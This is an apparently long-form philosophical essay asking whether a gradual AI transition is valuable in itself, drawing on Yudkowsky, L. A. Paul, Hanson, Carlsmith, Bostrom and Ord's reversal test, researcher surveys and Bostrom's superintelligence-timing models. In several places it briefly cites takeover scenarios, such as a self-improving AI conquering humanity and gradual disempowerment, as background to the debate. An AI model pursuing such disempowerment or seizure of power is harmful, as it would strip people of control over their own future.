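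Even if the stages in between contain unique goods, a steady rise may not be the best way to enjoy them, because it never stops at any stage, and mastering a game or developing a style of music takes time. Yudkowsky thinks people should get smarter quickly enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so quickly that they can't integrate their new intelligence. If each stage took five years to enjoy properly, a ten-year transition with one sudden move in the middle could offer two full stages, while a steady rise would offer only part of each stage it passed through.

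The claim about order has much less support. In Masny's examples, the order of the stages seems to matter only when later stages build on earlier ones. Velleman's examples suggest the same about lives. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage. One divorces, finds happiness with somebody else, and comes to regard the first marriage as a dead loss. The other stays, and the marriage becomes happy because of what the couple went through. Velleman thinks the second life may be better, even if the two people are equally well off at every moment. The unhappy years come first in both lives, so the difference must lie in how the later happiness is connected to them.

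A society could have a similar experience with AI. Suppose it struggled for ten years with unreliable systems and unsuitable laws, and gradually learned to live well with the technology. Its citizens might look back on those years as the foundation of what they had achieved. Velleman says that learning from a misfortune redeems it, so that it no longer mars the person's life as it did. But another society that could avoid those ten years would have little reason to go through them, since it would have no misfortune to redeem.

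## Do people have a claim to understand and steer change while it happens?

The argument is that it is good in itself for people to steer their own lives and govern their own society. Both take time, because people have to see what is happening, think about it and act before the matter is settled. A sudden leap leaves no time for this, so people lose that control even if the outcome is good. They might accept ten years of bad laws and unreliable machines, which nobody would choose for their own sake, if that were the only way to have a say in what came afterward.

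The argument is still weakest where it infers from people's need for time that change should be gradual. A country could debate a change for years and then make it overnight, and people could live through a very slow change without steering any of it.

### Steering one's own life

In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers how a very powerful AI could help people without taking away their control over their own lives. Human helpers leave us plenty to do because they can't foresee and arrange every part of someone else's future. A much more powerful helper might do so much that people's choices no longer affected what happened to them. People might also rely on it so completely that they stopped trying, as some children do when their parents leave them a hundred million dollars.

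Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts a man will make $999,750 if left alone, and gives him $250 to ensure he has at least a million. The man seems to have earned 99.975 percent of the money himself, but if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million. If the AI instead gave him a million as a general policy and left him to earn his $999,750 on top, it would be giving him four thousand times as much. Yet in one sense it would be interfering less, because every dollar he earned would be a dollar he would not otherwise have had. Yudkowsky adds that people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do, so an AI that secretly arranged everything would not satisfy them.

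None of this requires change to be slow. A woman who sells her house and moves to Peru transforms her life within weeks, and the change depends entirely on her. Yudkowsky suggests changing people themselves slowly, at "some eudaimonic rate of personal improvement", meaning one that suits a flourishing life. But he doesn't say what that rate is, and the only reason he gives is that changing people is more fraught than changing their surroundings.

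He also wants the world to have stable rules. He once thought that courts followed earlier decisions out of respect for the past, and was surprised to learn that the main purpose is to make the law predictable so that people can plan. He suggests that the best gift from something like a god might be a world with better rules that people can understand and use for their own ends. For example, people don't pray for an exception to gravity when they fly, because they know how gravity works and that it has no exceptions.

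Stable rules don't clearly favor gradual change. Suppose the same number of people start a six-year training each year in both forty-year histories. In the gradual history, everyone graduates into a world that has moved 15 percent of the way through the transition since they began. In the leap history, about five in six of those who finish within the forty years graduate into the world they trained for, while the rest may find their training useless. If people can adjust to a 15 percent change, the gradual history lets them all keep control of their plans. If even a 15 percent change ruins a plan, the leap is better for most of them.

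### Governing together

People usually defend democracy by its results, but some philosophers think it would be valuable even if a wise dictator governed just as well. Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that this value rests on people's claim not to be anyone's social inferior. If a few people make decisions that bind everyone, and the others don't have an equal chance to influence those decisions, the others are their social inferiors, however kind the few may be. On this view democracy has constitutive value, because an equal chance to influence decisions is part of living together as equals.

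Basing the argument on equality avoids the difficulty that one voter among fifty million has almost no control over anything. But it makes the argument less useful against a leap. If a handful of companies pushed through a sudden transition, everyone else could object to who decided. They could not make that objection if every citizen had had an equal say in the leap, or if nobody had controlled the change. To object to the leap itself, they have to argue that it matters for a people to shape their society together, which is possible even though no single voter can do it.

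Estimates of how fast AI is improving give a rough sense of how much it could change between one vote and the next. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Published estimates of the time this length takes to double include about four months and about seven months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a four-year term | Growth over the term | A one-minute task becomes |
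|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 | 4,096 times | about 68 hours |
| 7 months | about 7 | about 116 times | just under 2 hours |

This doesn't mean that AI would be 4,096 times as intelligent or useful at the end of the term. Under this measure, a system counts as able to do a task even if it fails half the time, and the figure holds only if the doubling continues steadily for four years. It also doesn't measure how much daily life changes, which might be very little by the next election. Governments can pass laws between elections, but a voter comparing two candidates' policies on AI would be choosing how to govern systems that nobody had yet seen.

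At the faster rate, a country that wanted an election for every doubling could slow progress to a twelfth of its speed. It could also vote every four months, or give some decisions to a citizens' assembly that met all year. Self-government requires people to decide roughly as fast as things change, and a country can speed up its decisions as well as slow AI progress. But people still need time to read, argue and sometimes change their minds, and it is hard to see how they could do that properly every four months on every question AI raises.

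### A world people understand

People can steer only what they understand to some degree, and many also want to understand the world they live in for its own sake. This wish came up in a dispute over *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which Bostrom considers when launching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be best for people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

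In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that such a calculation leaves out preferences that existing people have. He said they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some even want "to live in a world which they understand". He also complained that in the surgery comparison, a utilitarian planner makes the decision without regard to the patient's wishes.

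Bostrom replied that AI could help a lot with understanding, by giving people better explanations and perhaps by enhancing their minds. He added that people already don't understand much of the world. We know how to use most devices, and to some extent our institutions, without knowing how they work, and even highly educated people lack a theory of quantum gravity. On the surgery, he assumed the patient would make the final decision and the analysis could help inform it.

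People know how to use their phones, what they cost and where to complain when they break, even if Bostrom is right that few could explain how they work. They have similar practical knowledge of landlords, schools and courts. They need this kind of knowledge to steer their lives, and a leap would make much of it useless overnight. An AI could teach them the new rules, perhaps within weeks, but by then the rules would already be in force. Like immigrants learning the laws of a new country, people would have had no part in making them.

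If people could understand the new world only after their minds were enhanced, they would have to decide whether to accept it before they understood what they were accepting.

### Judging a new life from close by

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many of life's biggest decisions are like this. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with the chapter *Becoming a Vampire*, in which you have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All your friends have done it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens and love their new lives, but they say you have to be a vampire to know what it's like. So you can't compare the two lives by imagining them. Your friends' enthusiasm is less helpful than it might be, because becoming vampires changed their preferences.

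Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, explains that a transformative experience both teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned from any description, and changes what they most care about or how they define themselves. Her real-life examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating. Even if someone can undo the decision, she says, they can't erase its effect on them.

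A sudden change to a world transformed by AI could be like this for everybody at once, if it changed what people cared about as well as their circumstances. It would also be harder to judge than Paul's vampire case, because nobody would have been through it already.

Small steps help because people judge unfamiliar things by the nearest familiar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can sensibly guess what a yellow one tastes like. It also reports the philosopher Amy Kind's view that a person with a good enough imagination can start from the experience of babysitting and gradually scale up to imagining being a parent.

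Suppose a country is considering letting AI decide all its lawsuits. Few citizens today could say what it would be like to live under such courts, or whether someone who lost a case would feel that anyone had listened to her. The country could begin by letting AI summarize the evidence. Five years later, AI could propose judgments for a human judge to sign, and after another five it could decide disputes over small debts, with a right of appeal to a person. A tenant who had lost a small claim decided by AI would have some idea of what it would be like to lose her home that way. The country could stop at any stage. If it handed over all lawsuits at once, it would make a single decision before its citizens had any of this experience.

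However, the people who judge each stage are changing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that love often transforms people in small steps. No single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet decades later the couple share a life they could not have imagined at the start. By the time the country considers the last stage, many of its citizens will have grown up with machine courts and may think human judges slow and arbitrary. The process will already have largely transformed the people judging it. Each decision may be well informed, but the citizens who began the process will never have approved where it ends.

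This may matter less for a society than for a person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that someone facing a transformative choice should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, much as a society combines the preferences of its members. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. But many of a society's future members are other people, and it seems fair for them to decide about the stages they will live through.

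Some philosophers deny that people need to know what an experience is like before they can rationally choose it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Choosing a leap with a guaranteed good outcome would be like choosing to look in the box. Paul replies that people who look aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires them to judge the experience's value for themselves instead of adopting other people's verdicts.

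She advises asking whether you want to discover who you will become. *Choosing to be changed* criticizes using this question as the sole basis for the decision, because it ignores moral reasons and the person's practical identity, roughly their sense of who they are. Both omissions would be worse in a vote on a leap, because citizens who were curious about the new world would also be choosing for neighbors who weren't and for children too young to have a view.

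### A leap with consent and a drift without it

Early on September 3, 1967, drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right. The government had spent years preparing them, and everybody knew what the change involved. Doing it gradually would have killed people. Swedes had rejected the idea by a large majority in a referendum twelve years earlier, so they could fairly object that they had not consented, but they had little reason to object to how suddenly it happened.

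Suppose that, after years of debate, the country's people understand the sudden AI transition and vote for it. A no vote would have prevented it, so the outcome depended on their choice in the way that Yudkowsky wants. If the transition changes their circumstances but not their values, they seem to have lost very little control. If it changes their values too, Paul's argument suggests that they could not have fully understood it. They could still consent, as couples do when they decide to have a child, but they would give up the chance to change course as they learned more. This matters less if they can trust the guarantee about the outcome, just as most people don't mind sleeping on a night train if they chose to board it and trust it to reach the right city.

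In the opposite case, change is a drift. Over sixty years, firms, schools and ministries each replace one AI system with a slightly better one, and no replacement is important enough for anyone to call a vote. By the end, people no longer make any of the decisions that matter. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen like this. A change that people turned out to like could also happen this way, but they would not have steered it either.

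Individuals often change gradually without choosing to. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that small everyday experiences can add up to a transformation that nobody chose. They describe a white person living in a nonwhite neighborhood who sees officials dismiss the residents and police treat the local youths roughly. Each incident could be an exception, but over time she may come to see them as evidence of racism. She probably understands her society better as a result, so unchosen change isn't always bad. But the slowness of the change didn't give her any more control over it.

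The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished between drifting into a new life and deliberately opting for one. In *Opting*, she held that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. *Big Decisions* (2017) compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not at the subatomic level or in outer space.

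If she is right, people who want control need steps large enough to notice, discuss and refuse, rather than the smallest steps possible. A single leap may be too big for them to judge, while ten thousand software updates are each too small for anybody to bother judging. The sixty-year drift could provide steps of the right size if the country stopped every five years to review what had changed and decide whether to continue or go back. The drift would be no slower between reviews, but people could steer it. Reviews would also help with a difficulty in Bostrom's surgery comparison. He acknowledges that there may be no particular moment when anyone launches superintelligence, only a continuous process of advances and deployments. In that case, somebody has to create a moment to ask for the patient's consent.

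The value therefore seems to lie in control rather than in gradualness, since the drift is very gradual but gives people no control, while the approved leap gives them a good deal. Gradualness has constitutive value only in cases like the courts, where people have to live through one stage to judge the next. Even then, people need real chances to refuse more than they need a lot of time, so twelve years of change with a binding vote each year could leave them more in charge of their future than sixty years of drift.

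## Is the preference for gradual change a bias?

Someone who is sure the AI transition will end well may still want it to take forty years. Part of that wish may come from caring about things that need time, such as the survival of a language. The rest may be discomfort with change that they mistake for a value.

### Fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of change. In 2023 he argued that our descendants would probably have alien values even if nobody built a superhuman AI. Human culture is very flexible, and over the last hundred thousand years its rate of change has roughly followed technology and economic growth. Hanson expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so, at which point a decade would bring more cultural change than five centuries do now.

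Hanson compares this future with the one that worries his followers most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, then conquers and kills everyone. He doubts that it matters much whether our descendants come from metal and mathematics or from sex and parenting. He also finds such sudden improvement implausible, though he grants that a single AI would be less likely than a world of many AIs to respect the property of obsolete humans.

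Hanson believes people put up with progress largely because they can't see where it is going. In four decades among futurists, he has watched vaguely optimistic audiences become deeply uncomfortable when someone described a distant future in detail. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had understood them in advance.

If he is right, slowing technology would only delay the arrival of the descendants people fear. But his own argument implies that speed matters. When values change slowly, people with the old values die before the new ones take over, but when change is fast, they have to live with newcomers who have more power. That is a reason to expect conflict, so slowness has instrumental value.

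Many people who fear AI have welcomed nearly every other new technology. They fear AI because they think a superhuman one could end the human species, much as humans have wiped out less intelligent species, not because they dislike change. This is a good defense of worrying about AI, but not of preferring the gradual one of the two forty-year histories, because the chance of catastrophe is the same in both.

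Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, which means treating AI as an alien out-group when future humans will be just as strange. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. It is reasonable, for example, to keep your children away from a neighbor who likes murder. Hanson expects companies to design AI systems to fit into human roles, and expects laws and incentives to restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AI systems that fit into the economy will have humanlike values. He also doubts that laws would restrain AI systems that held most of the hard power.

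But Carlsmith takes the point about future humans seriously. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, even after we had fully reflected on it, he says that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence it more, and no reason to relax about AI. He considers it a poor test to ask whether we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us, because beings who wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from wanting it. He suggests asking first whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong. Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed, and Carlsmith admits to still feeling uneasy about trying to control what future people value.

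Carlsmith's test is also relevant to pace. Values can change because people learn and reflect, or because competition rewards whoever holds the new ones. A slower transition might give people more time to reflect, which would again be an instrumental advantage. If people would endorse a change after full reflection, nothing in this exchange suggests that the change would be better if it happened slowly.

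### The reversal test

People might dislike rapid change for good reasons, so their dislike alone doesn't show that they are biased. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

One study asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper service that was much less reliable. Sixty percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second chose to keep what they had, and only about 6 percent of each chose the other group's service. People could easily become attached to a pace of change in the same way.

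Bostrom and Ord write about human intelligence. Many people think raising it would make the world worse, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would make the world better. Those who say no believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are peaks, so this would be surprising. They should explain why they believe it, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

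The test also applies to pace. Many people would reject both a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease in today's pace of change. The increase would fit a decade of change into a single year. With the decrease, a child born now would have to live to a hundred to see as much change as we expect in the next ten years.

That isn't very suspicious, because it only commits them to believing that the best pace lies somewhere in a hundredfold range. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Smaller changes make a harder test, because someone who objects to both a pace 10 percent faster and one 10 percent slower has to believe that the best pace is within about 10 percent of today's. If the best pace were equally likely to fall anywhere in the hundredfold range on a logarithmic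 scale, the chance of that would be about 4 percent.

It is also hard to say what today's pace is. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Daily life may not have sped up nearly as much. Anyone who thinks the present pace of AI is about right should say whether the old pace was too slow. Someone who was happy with the old pace, is happy with this one, and would be happy with the next is probably just favoring the status quo.

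Some people can pass the test by answering yes to the reversed question. Bostrom and Ord suggest the philosopher Michael Sandel may be one of them. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks people should be open to what they did not choose, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. Similarly, someone who wishes life changed more slowly than it does now isn't biased toward the present pace, though they could be wrong for other reasons.

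A defender of gradual change might instead say that gradualness is one good among several. A slower pace is more gradual but has drawbacks, such as delaying new medicines, so the best pace is somewhere in between. This explains why an intermediate pace would be best, but not why that pace should be close to today's. A concern for safety would also favor an intermediate pace, even if gradualness had no value of its own.

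Gradualness differs slightly from pace, so it helps to test the number of steps as well. Suppose forty yearly steps are better than one leap. Are 480 monthly steps better than forty, and 14,600 daily ones better still? Hardly anyone would care whether the steps were monthly or daily. The natural explanation is that people can't notice daily steps, let alone understand or refuse them. If dividing a change stops being useful once it no longer helps people notice, understand or refuse it, then it was probably useful for those purposes all along. A defender could reply that the final value of extra steps runs out, as the value of extra friends might, but it would be odd for it to run out at exactly that point.

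### A generation of slow change

In Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the same rise in intelligence would probably have been good if there had never been any poison.

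To test our attitude to the pace of change, suppose solar storms keep destroying delicate electronics, and all change slows to a tenth of its present speed for thirty years. A generation grows up in a world where a trade learned at eighteen lasts for life. Then the storms stop. Should these people return to today's pace, which is ten times what they are used to?

We can ask whether a society changing at a tenth of our pace should speed up to match ours. If we say yes, we are recommending the same tenfold acceleration that we refuse for ourselves. We might reply that people have already shown they can live at today's pace, whereas nobody has lived at ten times that speed. This is a sensible answer, but it is about what people can cope with, not whether gradual change has value of its own. If we say no, we should ask why we don't slow down too. Perhaps the answer is that each generation should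 keep the pace it knows.

In a closer parallel to the original story, people respond to the storms by using AI to make research and industry ten times as productive, so everything keeps changing at its present speed. When the storms end, change will speed up tenfold unless people give up some of that AI. Giving it up doesn't seem absurd, even though it was absurd to put the poison back in the original story.

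In this respect, pace is more like height than intelligence. Bostrom and Ord agree that we might reasonably prevent everyone from becoming four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are, and being taller would have no obvious benefit. Faster progress does have obvious benefits, so the comparison is far from perfect. But it shows that someone can want to keep a quantity where it is without being confused. Clarke (2016) also argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

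### Which replies save a final value?

The difficulty of adjusting can be a good reason not to make a change. The metric system is probably better than American units, but switching might be more trouble for the United States than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord think people tend to exaggerate this difficulty, because a society adjusts once and then enjoys the benefits permanently. Their argument works better for a single improvement than for a faster pace of change, which requires continual adjustment. Schools, for example, would have to keep rewriting what they teach.

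Small steps don't always lower adjustment costs. If the cost of a step grows with the square of its size, one step of 40 units costs 1,600, while forty steps of one unit cost 40 in total. But if every step costs the same, as when schools have to replace their textbooks however much has changed, the single large step costs a fortieth as much as the forty small ones.

Adjustment costs give gradual change only instrumental value, because this reason to prefer it disappears if the costs do. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right. The genie would also reverse the traffic signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Nebel says many people would deny that Parliament should still prefer the left because it is the status quo. A similar genie could remove the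 adjustment costs of a sudden leap in AI by giving everyone the skills and laws they needed the next morning.

Limits on how fast people learn are a better answer to the reversal test, because they explain why there should be a best pace. A student who can learn ten new words a day will be bored if her teacher gives her one, and if he gives her a hundred she will forget most of the hundred. People may likewise want some change in their lives but be unable to follow too much of it. This limit would depend on human minds rather than on what people are used to, so somebody would have to measure it, and it might be well above or below today's pace.

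An evolutionary version of the argument would probably favor a much slower world than ours. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have brought some traits close to their best values, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. If evolution also fitted human learning to a particular pace of cultural change, that pace was the pace of prehistory, when many people probably never saw a new kind of tool. Bostrom and Ord would add that our environment has changed a great deal since then, and that evolution did not optimize for human happiness.

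Limits on how fast people can learn also give gradualness only instrumental value. If a safe drug let people learn ten times as fast, the best pace of change might be ten times as fast too. Uncertainty also gives gradualness only instrumental value. Bostrom and Ord point out that unknown consequences can be better or worse than expected, so uncertainty favors the present only when the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. The comparison between the two histories leaves uncertainty out, since people already know how things turn out.

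Nebel accepts that costs, uncertainty and the effort of deciding can all justify keeping things as they are. But he thinks status quo bias can be fully rational even when none of them applies. His argument rests on Cohen's conservatism, which gives us a reason to preserve valuable things only if they already exist. He doesn't claim that something is worth preferring merely because it is the status quo.

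In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret the exchange. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can argue that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change might still outweigh the damage.

A pace of change can be part of a way of life. Apprenticeship makes sense only if skills stay useful for much longer than they take to learn, so a much faster pace could end it. A career in science makes sense only if there is something new to find, so a near standstill could end scientific careers. Someone who values both therefore has a reason beyond habit to oppose either change in pace.

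Nebel's view also allows a consistent answer to the solar storms story. He draws on a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people's preferences depend on their starting point. A woman who has x may prefer it to y, though she would prefer y if she had y instead. Her preferences are consistent because she never has both at once. People who grew up during the storms could likewise rationally prefer their own pace, just as we could rationally prefer today's.

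But this supports whatever pace of change people already have, as long as the life they have built around it is worth keeping. People who had grown up with a great upheaval every year, and had built good lives around it, would have just as much reason to keep the upheavals. On this view, existing ways of life have final value, and a particular pace has constitutive value if such a life depends on it. Gradualness therefore has value only where people's way of life already depends on gradual change. Nebel also warns that we may prefer the status quo too often and use the conservative principle to rationalize that preference.

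Someone could set aside reasons like these and say they just want change to be gradual. Nebel argues that if all our reasons come from our own desires, it is hard to call such a preference irrational. Better information often wouldn't remove it, and it seems no more arbitrary than caring about oneself. But a preference can be rational in this sense even if what is preferred isn't good. Other people might have reason to respect the wish for gradual change, as they would a wish to be buried at sea, without thinking that gradual change made history better.

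### What surveys have asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its autumn 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. Roughly 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 percent the current rate, and 38 percent a faster one. In a later version of the paper, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

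Nearly three-quarters of these researchers chose a different pace from the one they had, so they don't seem strongly attached to it. But the question was about what would make them optimistic about outcomes, so their answers don't show whether they value gradual change in itself. A researcher who thinks slow progress is safer would choose a slower rate, and so might one who thinks gradual change is good in itself. Another might value gradual change and still choose a faster rate because she expects it to save more lives. The "current rate" also meant the rate in 2023. If AI progress has sped up since then, someone who chose the current rate might now want a slowdown without having changed her mind.

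Researchers have become more worried about outcomes, too. For the next edition of its survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analyzed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, reports a median estimate of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Anyone who expects that much danger has a strong reason to want a slower pace, whether or not they value gradual change for its own sake.

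The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent said developers of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. According to Playtech, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1 percent expected it to be bad. So even if every pessimist wanted a slowdown, about one respondent in ten wanted one without expecting AI to turn out badly. That is only about ten people, and they may have thought a slower pace would make a good outcome better or more likely.

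None of these questions separates pace from expected results. A question that did would describe the two forty-year histories in plain words, including everything they have in common, and ask whether people preferred a little change each year, preferred the whole change at once after twenty years, or had no preference. Some people won't believe the guarantees, so the survey should also ask whether they did and what they thought might still go wrong. Someone who chose the gradual history and mentioned a danger probably chose it because they expected better results.

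The survey could check for status quo bias with a method that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser used. They asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and an option became much more popular when the question said that much of the money was already in it. A survey about AI could tell some people that the world is already on the gradual path, tell others that it is heading for a leap, and tell the rest neither. If people mostly preferred whichever path they were told they were on, Hanson's suspicion would look well founded. If most people in all three groups believed the guarantees and still chose gradual change, their preference would be much harder to dismiss as attachment to the present course. The survey could also include people who have lived through something like a leap, such as East Germans old enough to remember 1990, because people who have known only gradual change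 may prefer it for that reason.

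## What does a slower transition cost, and what would gradualness have to be worth?

Someone who passes every test for bias and believes every guarantee could still want gradual change, but they would have to weigh it against the harm of delay. The greatest harm is probably that people would die waiting for medicine that AI could have provided sooner. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tries to work out how much delay is justified despite those deaths.

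### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance in the paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist, whereas an impersonal stance also counts people who might exist later. He thinks it is misleading to compare launching superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. A healthy person can decline to play Russian roulette and go on living, but without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die within a few decades anyway.

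People have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

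Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

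This calculation shows when a gamble raises the average number of years people live, but people don't usually decide whether to risk their lives that way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even if they also got $10,000 for winning. Bostrom therefore treats the 97 percent as a first step and moves on to more complicated models.

### How long to wait for safety

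People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Suppose each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, which gives them the average of 40 more years. If the risk is 50 percent, another year of work cuts it to 45 percent. The chance of success rises by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent, which is worth far more than the 2.5 percent of people who die in the meantime. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, and eventually waiting stops being worthwhile. Bostrom's formulas imply that this happens when the risk reaches

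(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk (about 0.105 if it removes a tenth of what remains each year). The result is about 19 percent. If the starting risk is higher than that, people should wait until it falls to that level. Otherwise they should launch at once.

Bostrom then considers discounting and risk aversion. Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, usually favors waiting, because the centuries that people might gain count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favor hurrying, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Risk aversion favors waiting, because it makes a thousandth year of life worth less than a fiftieth. The table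 gives the waiting times he finds best when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Risk at the start | Simplest model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

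The speed of safety work matters even more. In the simplest model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and never falls, people should launch immediately, because they gain nothing by waiting. If safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, they should wait only 1.7 years, because by then little risk is left to remove. They should wait longest when safety work reduces the risk at a rate between these two.

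However, all these waits are probably too short, because people in the model die faster than real people do. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. The model's 2.5 percent would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The average person has 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come late in that period. With 0.76 percent in the same formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent rather than 19. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. This correction goes slightly too far, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the best wait still depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

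### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the real system to test. Between building AGI and releasing it, they could use the system to help with this work, so the risk would fall quickly at first, then more slowly once they had solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk it poses shrinks by 10 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then shrinks at 70 percent a year for three or four months, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20 percent at the start of the five years, developers should pause for about four months before releasing AGI. If it is 50 percent, they should pause for about 16 months. But if the risk is 20 percent and they can also speed up the first stage, they should build AGI as soon as possible and then pause for about 16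 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would release AGI nearly four years earlier than otherwise, and the pause would come when safety work is most effective.

He doesn't think this supports any particular policy, because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. It might come too early, so that people see no point in it and refuse to pause again later. It might exempt the armed forces and push AI research into secret military projects. It might never end. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they can wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons for waiting may have replaced them.

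Under "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers hurry, stop, and then release a system that changes nearly everything, so the transition is not gradual. Bostrom thinks his main points should also apply to a more continuous process, but his models contain only a launch date. They account for the losses from delay and leave out any value that small steps might have in themselves.

### Whose interests count?

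In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out much of what existing people want. Many care about future generations, for example, but Bostrom considers only their concern for other people alive today. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is only guessing, but the people in Bostrom's models accept far more risk than that. In the version with risk aversion, people who start with a 50 percent risk and cut it by a tenth each year launch when it is still about 21 percent.

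Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes the paper for not mentioning consent. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can disown any reckless policy by saying he was only exploring one moral view.

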